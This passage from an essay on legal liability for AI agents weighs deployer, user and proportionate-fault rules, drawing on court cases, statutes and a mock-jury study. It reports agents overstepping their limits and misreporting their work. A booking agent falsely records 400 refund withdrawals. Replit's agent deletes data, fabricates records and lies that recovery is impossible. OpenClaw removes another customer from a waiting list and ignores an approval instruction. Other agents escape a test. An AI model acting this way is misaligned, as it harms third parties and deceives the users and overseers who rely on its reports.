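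German courts usually treat a search engine as an indirect participant in any harm done by the pages it lists, so it has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court declined to apply that rule because the overview did more than list pages. It answered the search with a "yes", organised the accusations under its own headings and asserted connections that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to the public, and "only it has influence" over the service and its algorithms, according to the judgment (English translation by PPC Land, 2026). This type of claim did not require proof of fault.

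Google replied that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court held that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. It added that the narrower rule would leave a gap, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the accusations. The booking guests would face a similar gap if the platform could deny responsibility for the withdrawals, since no employee or outside party had made the false entries.

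The ruling gives limited support to a claim for damages, because it is an interim injunction and awards none. It forbids Google to repeat most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Jacqueline So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google was set to appeal.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the Munich judgment as converging with rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, though the Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) contrasts the Munich judgment with a Berlin decision from four days later. The Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims, reasoning that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other websites and that the search company only provides the technical framework.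 The different legal claims may explain part of the disagreement, but the two courts also saw the search company's role differently.

Even if the Munich ruling survives, it does not distinguish deployers from developers. Google trains its own models and runs its own search page, so the court could truthfully say that nobody else influenced the system. That would not be true of a platform that rents its model. The ruling also concerns a factual error, and the court did not rely on any metric in its reasoning.

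In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, several companies are involved in the alleged harm. Workday sells software that employers use to sort job applications, which makes it a deployer and the employers its users. Rejected applicants accuse Workday of discrimination. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the federal court in California found it plausible that employers had delegated the traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. The claim that Workday (the company, not its software) was the employers' "agent" therefore survived a motion to dismiss. This theory lets applicants sue the vendor as well as the employer that turned them down.

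The court in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* has not decided whether anyone suffered discrimination. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed an age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Judge Rita Lin said the critical issue was whether the system disadvantaged applicants over 40. In June 2026, Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report, Lin also allowed claims under California law to proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from that state. In July, according to Law360's page on the case, she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately.

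More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. It argues that employers switch on and configure the tools and make every hiring decision. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or no reply, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at the nearly 500 that had not. That comparison would be more useful if it included rejection rates, since most applicants for most jobs are rejected or get no reply. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

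*Mobley* is closer to over-optimisation than the other two cases, because it involves a score for how well a résumé matches a job posting, used as a proxy for the applicant's suitability. But the applicants complain of unequal treatment by race, sex, age and disability, not of software gaming its score. The case therefore provides a rule about who can be sued. That rule may be narrow, because federal discrimination law expressly defines "employer" to include an employer's agents.

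### When the deployer sets a harmful target

In November 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other patients sued UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, in a federal court in Minnesota. The complaint concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It alleges that managers told employees to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined those who did not. Patients have brought a similar suit against Humana, another insurer.

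If the allegation is true, an estimate became a target. A prediction of 20 days can be useful even if some patients need 15 and others 30. Under a 1% rule, a patient who needs 30 days loses cover on about day 20, and the prediction looks accurate because employees ended cover to match it. The complaint also alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The high reversal rate may partly reflect which patients chose to appeal. UnitedHealth denies using the program to make coverage decisions.

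In February 2025 the court dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. It allowed two contract-based claims to proceed because the insurer had promised in its own documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true. Both surviving claims depend on whether the insurer kept that promise, so neither makes it unlawful merely to set a harmful target.

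nH Predict is not an AI agent, and the people under pressure were employees. The suit is still useful for thinking about deployers, because it shows that a person in the loop offers little protection if that person's job depends on the same metric.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act tries to prevent such failures by giving deployers duties before anyone suffers harm. Under the Act, an employer that buys screening software is the "deployer", and the software's vendor is usually the "provider". The duties apply to high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and health insurance pricing.

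Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must monitor the system and, if it seems to pose a risk, suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must ensure that any input data they control is relevant and representative, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The authority to intervene matters most for over-optimisation, because an overseer without it can see the agent's score rising but cannot stop the agent.

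Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

Even then, the duties would do little for the booking guests. Handling hotel complaints is probably not a high-risk use, and regulators enforce the Act. The Munich court observed that under the parts already in force, an injured party can only complain to the market surveillance authority, apart from any claims available under national law.

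### Making whoever runs the model pay

The LessWrong post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes a simpler rule, under which anyone who deploys a model would answer for its actions as if they had performed them. If Google ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own hardware, Google would be responsible, not Kimi's developer. A person who ran the open-weight model DeepSeek at home would be responsible for what it did. The post argues that regulation works best when the single party most capable of preventing a harm bears full responsibility for it, because that party must then reduce the harm and cannot use paperwork to escape responsibility.

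One commenter adds that negligence rules can discourage testing. A company that finds a dangerous shortcut and deploys the agent anyway has created evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to test. Under a no-fault rule, the company pays for the harm whether or not it knew about the shortcut, so finding it early can only save money.

The proposal goes too far when it extends to criminal law. If a crime requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had that intent, even if nobody at the company did. A commenter objects that when a dog bites someone, the owner should pay the medical bills, but the law should not treat the owner as having bitten the victim on purpose. The post's defender replies that an AI is more like an employee than a dog. But another commenter points out that prosecutors seldom charge a company over one-off misconduct by a junior employee. The civil half of the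 proposal avoids this problem because the guests could recover their refunds without anyone deciding what the agent intended.

It is also unclear who would be liable under the rule in the booking case. The platform built the agent, but it pays for access to a model that probably runs under the developer's control. In one of the post's examples, Anthropic runs its Claude model on hardware rented from Google, and Anthropic remains responsible. Read literally, the same test might make the developer pay for the 400 withdrawals. A law would have to define the deployer as the company that sets an agent's instructions and permissions, wherever the model runs.

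### The small deployer

The main objection to deployer liability is that a small company cannot inspect a model it rents. Reed and colleagues add that developers may keep known risks confidential. If one party bears all the liability, it can therefore be held responsible for things it neither knew about nor controlled.

Deployers can exercise much of their control without inspecting the model. The platform could have stopped the agent after ten files and telephoned a guest. Since no guest had withdrawn a claim, one call would have exposed the problem. The platform could also have required guests to confirm withdrawals.

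Spot checks are much less useful against rare failures. If an agent takes a harmful shortcut once in 10,000 jobs, checking 100 jobs gives only about a 1% chance of catching it. The objection to deployer liability is strong in such cases. A no-fault rule would still make the platform pay, and would have to be justified on the grounds that the platform chose to expose its guests to the risk and can insure against it.

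The platform can try to recover the cost from the developer through their contract. Frankfurt Kurnit says that businesses can ask vendors to cover losses from an agent's unauthorised actions, while vendors can try to disclaim liability and require human oversight. A small hotel platform has little bargaining power against a leading laboratory, so it will often have to accept the laboratory's terms. The contract does not bind the guests, who can recover from the platform first, provided it can afford to pay, and leave the two companies to argue over who bears the loss.

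### The booking platform under deployer liability

Under a no-fault rule for deployers, the 120 guests would need to show only that the platform's agent had closed their valid claims. The platform would then owe them $30,000, even if it could show that the model had behaved unexpectedly or that the hotel owner had asked for speed.

The decided cases would not support that result for the guests. *Moffatt* suggests that a tribunal would treat the agent's entries as the platform's own, but Moffatt won because he had relied on false information, which the guests did not do. The Munich reasoning might support an order for the platform to stop describing the claims as withdrawn, but without any payment to the guests. *Mobley* depends on discrimination statutes that have no obvious counterpart for hotel refunds. The guests' best existing claim is probably still for breach of the platform's terms.

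A no-fault rule would give the platform good reason to change its dashboard and require confirmations, but it would do less to change the model. If the same shortcut cost each of 1,000 platforms $500 a year, none of them would have much reason to pursue the developer, although together they would lose $500,000 a year. Unless the platform could recover the money, the rule would also leave the hotel owner, who gave the order that evening, better off by the $30,000 that the hotel should have refunded.

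## The case for user liability

The agent in the booking case did nothing until the hotel owner gave it a task. The owner chose the goal and the deadline, and the hotel kept the money from every refund it did not pay. The owner also knew things that neither company could know, such as which guests had complained at the front desk and which rooms really had no hot water. The bill in the Ohio Legislature starts from this position.

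The argument is partly about incentives. A user who is never liable does best by asking for a result and ignoring how the agent gets it. Suppose a ticket reseller tells an agent to buy 50 seats for a concert that limits each buyer to four. The reseller knows about the limit, and so knows that the agent can hardly succeed without breaking it, while the developer doesn't even know about the concert. If the reseller is liable for the consequences, it has a reason to ask for four seats or read the agent's plan first. Otherwise it profits from not asking how the agent will get the seats, and leaves no evidence that it wanted the limit broken.

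Users can already be sued over harm caused by AI. California's Assembly Bill 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, and Frankfurt Kurnit note that it covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system. A hotel owner sued in California could not argue that the agent acted alone, though the guests would still have to prove that the owner had wronged them.

### What an instruction authorises

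American agency law offers a way to decide which of an agent's acts should be attributed to the user. Actual authority depends on what the principal, here the user, communicated to the agent. It can be express, as in a command or a permission setting, or implied by the task or by the user repeatedly letting the agent do something without objecting. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that American judges often follow, extends actual authority to steps "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them.

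The instruction "get me a place in the class" covers logging in, checking the timetable, joining the waiting list and probably paying the usual fee. It does not cover cancelling a stranger's booking, because no sensible assistant would think the user wanted that. The scope is less clear if the user added "whatever it takes", or had watched the agent break the gym's rules a week earlier and thanked it. It is also unclear what software "reasonably understands", and the obvious substitute is what a human assistant would have understood from the same words.

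An agent has apparent authority when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. Suppose a user tells an agent to spend no more than $500 on a flight, and it buys a non-refundable ticket for $900. The airline saw only a customer's account and a valid card. It could argue that the user made the agent look authorised by giving it both, and that the $500 limit was a private matter between the user and the agent. Frankfurt Kurnit considers the question unsettled and expects the answer to depend partly on how the user set up the agent and what confirmations it asked for. Apparent authority protects people who rely on their dealings with an agent, so it would not help a bystander whom the agent pushed out of a class.

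A user's permission also has limits. In March 2026 a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose Comet agent logged into shoppers' Amazon accounts at their request. The court found that Amazon would probably succeed under federal and state hacking laws, because Comet had the shoppers' permission but not Amazon's. The case is on appeal. Amazon sued Perplexity and not its customers, so the court did not have to decide whether a shopper could also be liable.

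The case for user liability assumes that the user controls the agent. Christina Lee, a law professor whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing an agent in ways its user cannot see. A developer might configure a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. If the agent then buys an overpriced kettle, it would be odd to treat the purchase as the user's choice.

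Ordinary law also holds customers liable less readily than employers. A passenger who asks a taxi driver to reach the airport in 20 minutes does not normally have to compensate a pedestrian the driver hits, because the driver is an independent contractor who decides how to drive. The passenger might be liable, however, if they told the driver to run red lights. Someone using another company's agent is in much the same position as the passenger.

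### The FTC chair's remarks

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he rejected the idea of agents as independent actors. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," Ferguson said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson also criticised human-like descriptions of agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Some companies had described systems acting beyond human control, but Ferguson said later reviews of the audit trails showed those systems carrying out instructions someone had given them, according to *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026).

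It is less clear whom Ferguson meant by "someone". Reuters took him to mean developers, and *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) also presented his remarks as a message to AI companies. That reading fits the timing, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test that summer and broken into another company's systems. A developer testing its own agent is also the user, since it sets the task.

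Hennis argues that the same reasoning applies to whoever gives the instruction, including a customer's own staff. In Hennis's example, a sales team gives an agent permission to edit customer records and asks it to merge duplicates. The agent merges the records of two different customers and destroys one customer's history. The developer is responsible for any fault in the merging logic, and the team is responsible for granting access without a review step and not testing the instruction first.

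Ferguson's record supports the wider reading. In 2024 the FTC issued an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews, over Ferguson's dissent. The commission set that order aside in December 2025, observing that "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses" (quoted in Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*). Holland & Knight (2026) conclude that the agency will not restrict AI tools broadly just because someone could misuse them. If the toolmaker is not to blame for a fake review, responsibility most obviously falls on the person who ordered it.

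But unlike a person who orders a fake review, the user of an over-optimising agent asks for the goal and not for the harmful step. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) found the same pattern across dozens of breaches, in which agents improvised ways to reach objectives that people had set. An audit trail can prove that a user typed "get me a place", but not that the user wanted someone else to lose theirs.

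The remarks are not a rule either, and the FTC mainly polices businesses. It might investigate a hotel owner, but it is unlikely to investigate someone booking a workout.

### A place in a fitness class

An Australian man, whom reporters call Andrew, used OpenClaw, a program that connects an AI model to a person's accounts and tools. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, Andrew asked it to book his morning classes, and it got around the gym's limits to reserve them months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent removed the customer in first place, then told Andrew that it had "tested" this successfully and that he had moved from fourth to third. Andrew asked it to put the customer back, but it could not. Many readers doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products.

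The wording of the second request matters because a question authorises much less than an instruction. In Information Age's version, Andrew asked whether the agent could move him up, while in Axios' version he asked it to do so.

Andrew had some reason to be careful by then, at least if he had noticed that the agent had already broken the gym's booking limit. Another reason for care was that moving up a waiting list usually requires someone ahead to leave it. But few customers would guess that the gym's software let them cancel each other's places, and the agent described the removal only after carrying it out. Andrew's best chance to prevent the harm was earlier, when he could have required the agent to ask before changing anything. He ran the agent himself and chose its access, which made him its deployer as well as its user, so the incident is weaker evidence for making ordinary users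 liable than it first appears.

Public warnings may raise the standard of care for later users. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, said of the tool and its security that "it's simply not done yet", though few users will have seen that interview. The day after the gym story broke, Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access and approve their actions, particularly where other users might be affected. A user who ignored this advice and displaced a stranger next year would find it harder to argue that the harm was unexpected.

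American hacking law probably would not apply to a user like Andrew. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to access a system intentionally, so it does not fit harm caused by an agent's improvised actions. Ryan Calo, quoted by the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, thinks criminal liability would require at least recklessness from whoever built or prompted the system. Negligence is a more realistic claim, although the displaced customer would have trouble putting a value on a place in a queue.

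### The Replit deletion

The user was the victim in a 2025 case involving the software investor Jason Lemkin, who was building a prototype on top of a contacts database with Replit's coding agent. He had typed the main limits for the agent in capital letters. Huang (2026) reports in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that on the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 executives' records and fabricated 4,000 user records to cover the damage. It then falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered.

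Lemkin knew enough to be wary, since he had begun to lose trust in the agent by the eighth day. But he could see very little of what it was doing, because it was misreporting its own work. He also had little power to stop it, because typed limits work only if the model follows them, whereas a permission setting can block a command outright.

If liability depends on what the user instructed, it would not fall on Lemkin, who had forbidden what the agent did. For a user who is also the victim, "user liability" means bearing the loss alone. If the database had held other people's orders, those customers would have been third parties. Lemkin could have shown them his instructions, but they might still have asked why he let an agent he was beginning to distrust work on live data without a backup.

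A Meta researcher set an explicit limit by telling OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and wait for approval. The agent's memory system lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Stop commands sent by phone had no effect, and the researcher had to shut the program down by hand.

Huang explains such failures as a mismatch of levels. People authorise a task, software checks individual operations, and the harm comes from the combined outcome. A user can approve 47 individually reasonable operations without approving their combined result.

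### Terms of service and the AI AGENT Act

Terms of service can leave a user with losses that a court might otherwise have assigned to the supplier. Suppose the terms cap the supplier's liability at the $200 the user paid in fees, and the agent destroys data worth $50,000. If the cap is valid, the user bears $49,800 of the loss. If the terms also require human oversight, a user who skips a check breaches them, which gives the supplier another defence.

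None of this binds a third party. The customer who lost a place on the waiting list never accepted any AI company's terms, so a cap in those terms could not reduce that customer's claim. The terms can still determine who ultimately bears the cost. If an outsider wins $10,000 from the supplier, an indemnity clause may let the supplier recover it from the user. But a user with only $2,000 would leave the supplier $8,000 short, so the clause is worth little against people without money or insurance. Courts may also be sceptical of a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent. When an agent clicks "accept" on its user's behalf, it is not yet clear whether the user has had proper notice of the terms.

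Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill proposed in 2026, would regulate the permission users give AI agents. The Regulatory Review reports that consumer agents would have to keep records of their actions and work under user authorisation that is transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would identify technical standards for how agents authenticate themselves to online platforms and interact with them.

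Such records could help either side in a lawsuit. If Andrew had authorised the agent only to manage his own bookings, he could show that removing a stranger was outside its scope. A user who had ticked a box allowing any action would find that harder to argue. The requirements would help less with the 47 approvals, where every operation is within scope but the outcome is not. Revocation would have helped the Meta researcher only if the software had then stopped.

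### The moral crumple zone

User liability could worsen what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who had to take over suddenly from automation that normally did most of the flying.

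Approval screens can put a user in the same position. The supplier decides what each screen shows and how often it appears, and every click on "allow" becomes evidence that the user consented. Checking each step properly would also take up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

Elish's objection is a good reason not to blame users automatically, but some users are careless. The ticket reseller asked for something that could hardly be done honestly. Other users switch off confirmations to save a few seconds, or keep using an agent that has already broken a rule for them. Negligence law can distinguish these people from Lemkin and the Meta researcher, who had set explicit limits, whereas strict liability would make all of them pay if their agents harmed an outsider. The case for user liability is therefore much stronger as a duty to take reasonable care than as a no-fault rule.

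### The hotel owner's instruction

The hotel owner's order to clear the backlog gave the agent actual authority to read the files, write to guests and perhaps offer refunds, but it did not authorise false withdrawals. The owner could not change the agent's permissions and may not have known that "withdrawn" counted as closed.

The owner's conduct the next morning is harder to excuse. The owner knew that many of the guests had valid complaints, so a report of 400 closed disputes and no refunds should have looked wrong. An owner who understood what had happened and kept the money would probably have ratified the withdrawals, while one who never opened the report might only be careless.

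Under strict user liability, the owner would owe the guests $30,000. That is only what the hotel should have refunded anyway, and a false entry in the platform's files probably did not cancel the debt, so the threat of paying it is a weak deterrent. If only 48 of the 120 guests pursued their claims, the hotel would pay $12,000 and keep $18,000. To make carelessness unprofitable, a court would have to add a penalty or the guests' costs of recovering their money.

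Even an owner who wanted to prevent a repeat of the harm could do little except word the next instruction differently. That safeguard is unreliable, because Li and colleagues found that the same change of wording affects different models differently.

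## Dividing the loss by share of fault

The developer, the platform and the hotel owner each had some chance to prevent or repair the harm in the booking case. If only one of them has to pay, the other two have little reason to change. A court can instead divide the damages according to how much each was at fault.

Suppose a court finds the developer 50% at fault for not warning the platform about shortcuts it knew its model took. The court finds the platform 30% at fault for counting withdrawals as closed disputes without asking guests to confirm them, and the owner 20% at fault for ignoring a suspicious report the next morning. Of the $30,000, the developer owes $15,000, the platform $9,000 and the owner $6,000. Each guest who lost $250 receives $125 from the developer, $75 from the platform and $50 from the owner.

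Sharing the loss can weaken the incentive to prevent it. If a confirmation step would have cost the platform $10,000 and prevented the whole $30,000 loss, it was worth the money, but the platform's share of the loss is only $9,000, so it saves $1,000 by skipping the step. A rule based on fault partly corrects this, because each party's share depends on how the others behave. If the developer and the owner had both been careful, the platform would have been the only party at fault and would have owed the full $30,000. The platform therefore has more reason to pay for confirmations when it expects the others to be careful.

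### People who chose the agent and people who did not

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) divides the loss according to who chose to rely on an agent and how much they knew about it. It uses "deployer" broadly enough to cover both the booking platform and the hotel owner.

A doctor who buys an AI agent to read scans expects to benefit from it and can decide how far to trust it. Leaving doctors to bear their own losses from the agent's mistakes encourages them to check its work. If doctors knew exactly how well each agent performed, they would also buy the better ones, and developers would have to improve their agents even without the threat of lawsuits. But developers cannot fully predict what their agents will do, so they cannot tell buyers everything. Herbosch would therefore make developers liable to deployers too, and favours strict liability for very complex products such as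 self-driving cars. A careless deployer would recover less, and a deployer given better information would have to take more care.

A patient whose scan the agent misreads made no such choice, and may not know that the doctor used AI. The same is true of a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car. Leaving the loss with these people does not prevent harm, because they could not have acted differently. Herbosch would give them a claim against both the developer and the deployer. A court would ask whether relying on the agent was reasonable given what the deployer knew, rather than hold the deployer strictly liable. For a simple agent and a fully informed deployer, the result would be close to strict liability. A doctor whose agent was better than human doctors could still be liable if a much better agent was reasonably available.

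The booking guests are outsiders on this view, so they could claim against everyone who was at fault. The developer's warnings to the platform would affect how the defendants divide the loss. If the developer had warned that its model sometimes closes tasks without doing them, the platform's decision to let it record withdrawals unsupervised would look much worse. The court might then swap their shares, making the platform 50% at fault and the developer 30%, which would save the developer $6,000. This rewards useful warnings, but it could tempt developers to publish long lists of every conceivable failure, so a court would have to ignore warnings that no deployer could act on.

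### Colorado's rule for discrimination cases

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) divides liability by fault in cases where automated technology materially influences "consequential decisions" about people. It replaces a broader AI law that the state had already postponed once. The US Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against that earlier law (Davis Polk, 2026). The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, although xAI's challenge could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

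When someone sues under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws over such a decision, the court must determine each developer's and deployer's share of the fault. For example, an employer might score a recruitment agent on how quickly it fills vacancies, and the agent might start dropping applicants who ask for disability accommodations because their interviews take longer to arrange. If the damages are $100,000 and the court finds the developer 60% at fault and the employer 40%, the developer owes $60,000 and the employer owes $40,000.

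A developer is liable under this rule only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If the employer had bought a tool for scheduling interviews and used it to reject people, the developer would owe nothing under the rule. The exemption depends on how the deployer used the product, so the rule would still cover a developer whose recruitment agent took an unexpected shortcut while recruiting.

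The law sets no method for measuring relative fault. It also adds no new right to sue, so applicants must rely on existing discrimination laws. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law's own requirements, and companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation first (Holland & Knight, 2026). The booking guests could not use the fault rule, because their complaint is about false records, not discrimination.

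### When one party cannot pay

Suppose the hotel owner goes bankrupt before paying the guests anything. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the guests collect $24,000 and lose $6,000. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the whole award from any liable defendant, so they lose nothing as long as the developer or the platform can pay.

A court may still have to decide which of the solvent defendants covers the shortfall. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, find that American courts and statutes usually divide it in proportion to the remaining parties' fault. In one California case, two solvent defendants with shares of 10% and 40% ended up with 20% and 80%. Applied to the booking case, the same method gives these results:

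| Who cannot pay | Rule | Developer pays | Platform pays | Guests lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Proportionate | $15,000 | $9,000 | $6,000 |
| Owner | Joint and several | $18,750 | $11,250 | $0 |
| Owner and developer | Proportionate | $0 | $9,000 | $21,000 |
| Owner and developer | Joint and several | $0 | $30,000 | $0 |

The choice between the rules determines who bears the risk that a wrongdoer can't pay. The guests did nothing wrong and had no say in which model the platform rented. The platform chose its supplier and the hotels it served, and could have checked whether they could pay. This is a good argument for joint and several liability, but the rule can be harsh. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the victim and a rich defendant are each 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss, and a poor defendant is 98% at fault. The rich defendant may have to pay $99,000.

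Some American states compromise by applying joint and several liability only to a defendant with more than half of the fault. If the threshold were 51%, the developer's 50% share would fall just short, and the guests would lose the owner's $6,000. With one more percentage point of fault, the developer could be liable for the full $30,000. It therefore matters how reliably juries can assign percentages.

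Colorado's law does not create joint and several liability, although it does not change what existing law permits. A rejected applicant could therefore win the case and still be unable to collect a bankrupt company's share of the damages.

### Contribution, indemnities and insurance

A defendant that pays more than its share can usually recover the excess from the others through a contribution claim. If the platform paid the guests all $30,000, it could seek $15,000 from the developer and $6,000 from the owner, and would bear the remaining $9,000. If the owner were bankrupt, the platform could seek $18,750 from the developer and would bear $11,250.

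An indemnity clause can undo the court's division. If the platform had agreed to cover the developer's liability, it would bear the developer's $15,000 as well as its own $9,000. Although the court found the developer mostly to blame, the developer would pay nothing and have less reason to fix the model. In its discrimination cases, Colorado voids such clauses when they protect a company from liability for its own conduct. A developer can still rely on such a clause if the deployer used its product in an unintended way and the developer met certain other duties under the law.

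Nguyen and colleagues would mostly let developers and deployers divide the loss by contract, because both are likely to be corporations able to negotiate. That is reasonable when both are large, but Colorado's approach makes more sense for a small platform with little bargaining power.

Insurance can protect victims without making one defendant pay another's share. If the owner had a policy that covered the agent's actions, the insurer would pay the $6,000 and the guests would recover everything under either rule. Colorado's law leaves companies free to claim on such policies. But an insured owner has less reason to read the morning report, unless the insurer charges careless customers more or makes them pay part of each claim. Herbosch suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover part of the harm from agents with wider public benefits.

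### Agents from several suppliers

Dividing fault becomes harder when one agent hands work to others. Suppose the platform's agent asks a second company's agent to summarise the guests' messages and a third company's agent to update the files. A guest writes, "I'll wait to hear from you." The summarising agent reports that the guest has no further requests, and the updating agent records a withdrawal. The summary was a little careless and the update followed from it, but neither alone would have cost the guest $250. The platform may never have heard of either supplier, because its agent picked them that evening.

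Srinivasan argues that existing rules fit such combinations poorly. Product liability rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer selected the parts in advance. An employer's liability depends on finding someone who authorised the work. The rules for joint wrongdoers could apply, but a court needs evidence of what each agent contributed, and most systems do not record what passes between agents.

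Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose between joint and several liability, proportional fault and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible. Proportional fault would be the hardest for the guests to use, since they would have to work out what each of three companies did. The presumption would let them start with one company, which would then have to prove that another was to blame. The presumption would also give that company a reason to keep good records and to let its agent use only suppliers that accept their share of the risk. In the booking case, the company would probably be the platform, because it built the agent that did the delegating.

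### How mock jurors divided the blame

In American trials, a jury often sets the percentages. To test how ordinary people would set them, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 people in the United States online and asked them to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases, each with a loss of $100,000.

The case closest to over-optimisation involves a restaurant owner who shares a web server with a neighbour's electronics store. The restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix a slow website, without mentioning the neighbour's files. The agent finds the server full, assumes that ordering and delivery data more than a week old is irrelevant, and deletes it without asking. Most of the deleted data belongs to the neighbour, who was supposed to manage the server but had ignored two emails recommending backups.

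In the other cases:

- A scammer uses a fan's fake recordings of an influencer's voice, one of them made with AI, to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan, adds a friend's advice to fast, and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long passages for strangers.

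The participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault, based on reasonable care, causation and foreseeability. In the first phase of the experiment, they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer. In the second, they learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. In the third, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed them the result as they entered each verdict.

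In the first phase, 36% of participants put some fault on the AI in at least one of their two cases. Participants put some fault on it in 37% of verdicts on the deleted data, but in only 10% of those on the diet plan, where the AI had done nothing wrong. People who thought of everyday AI systems as having minds were barely more likely to blame the AI.

Three participants who judged the leaked novel case first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When they had to leave out the AI, one added its 15 points to the deployer's share, making it 55%. Another scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. The third assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. On a $100,000 loss, the deployer would owe $55,000 under the first verdict and $30,000 under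 the third.

How often blame moved to the victim or user depends on where the AI's share should have gone. If the deployer should take all of it, as an employer does for an employee, then some of it went to the victim or user instead in 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI. If the other parties' shares should be scaled up in proportion, the victim or user received more than that in 27% of those verdicts. The 27% figure is better evidence of bias, because a juror with no preference between the parties would scale the shares up. It is not a net effect, though, because some participants moved blame the other way, including the one who gave the deployer 55%.

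This shift matters most when the user has no money. Suppose a juror in the booking case first gives the agent 20%, the developer 40%, the platform 24% and the owner 16%. Scaling the last three shares up to 100% gives the original split of 50%, 30% and 20%. But if the juror moves all of the agent's 20 points to the owner, the owner's share becomes 36%, or $10,800. If the owner is bankrupt, the guests lose $10,800 under proportionate liability instead of $6,000.

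The participants were also more consistent in ranking the parties than in assigning their shares of fault. They judged whether each party contributed to the harm, intended it, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. In the second phase, the party judged worse on these questions received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. But when two parties were judged the same, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time. In the booking case, ten points are worth $3,000. A jury's finding that the developer was more at fault than the platform would therefore be more reliable than its finding that the split was exactly 50 to 30.

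### Autonomy and the effect of naming the developer

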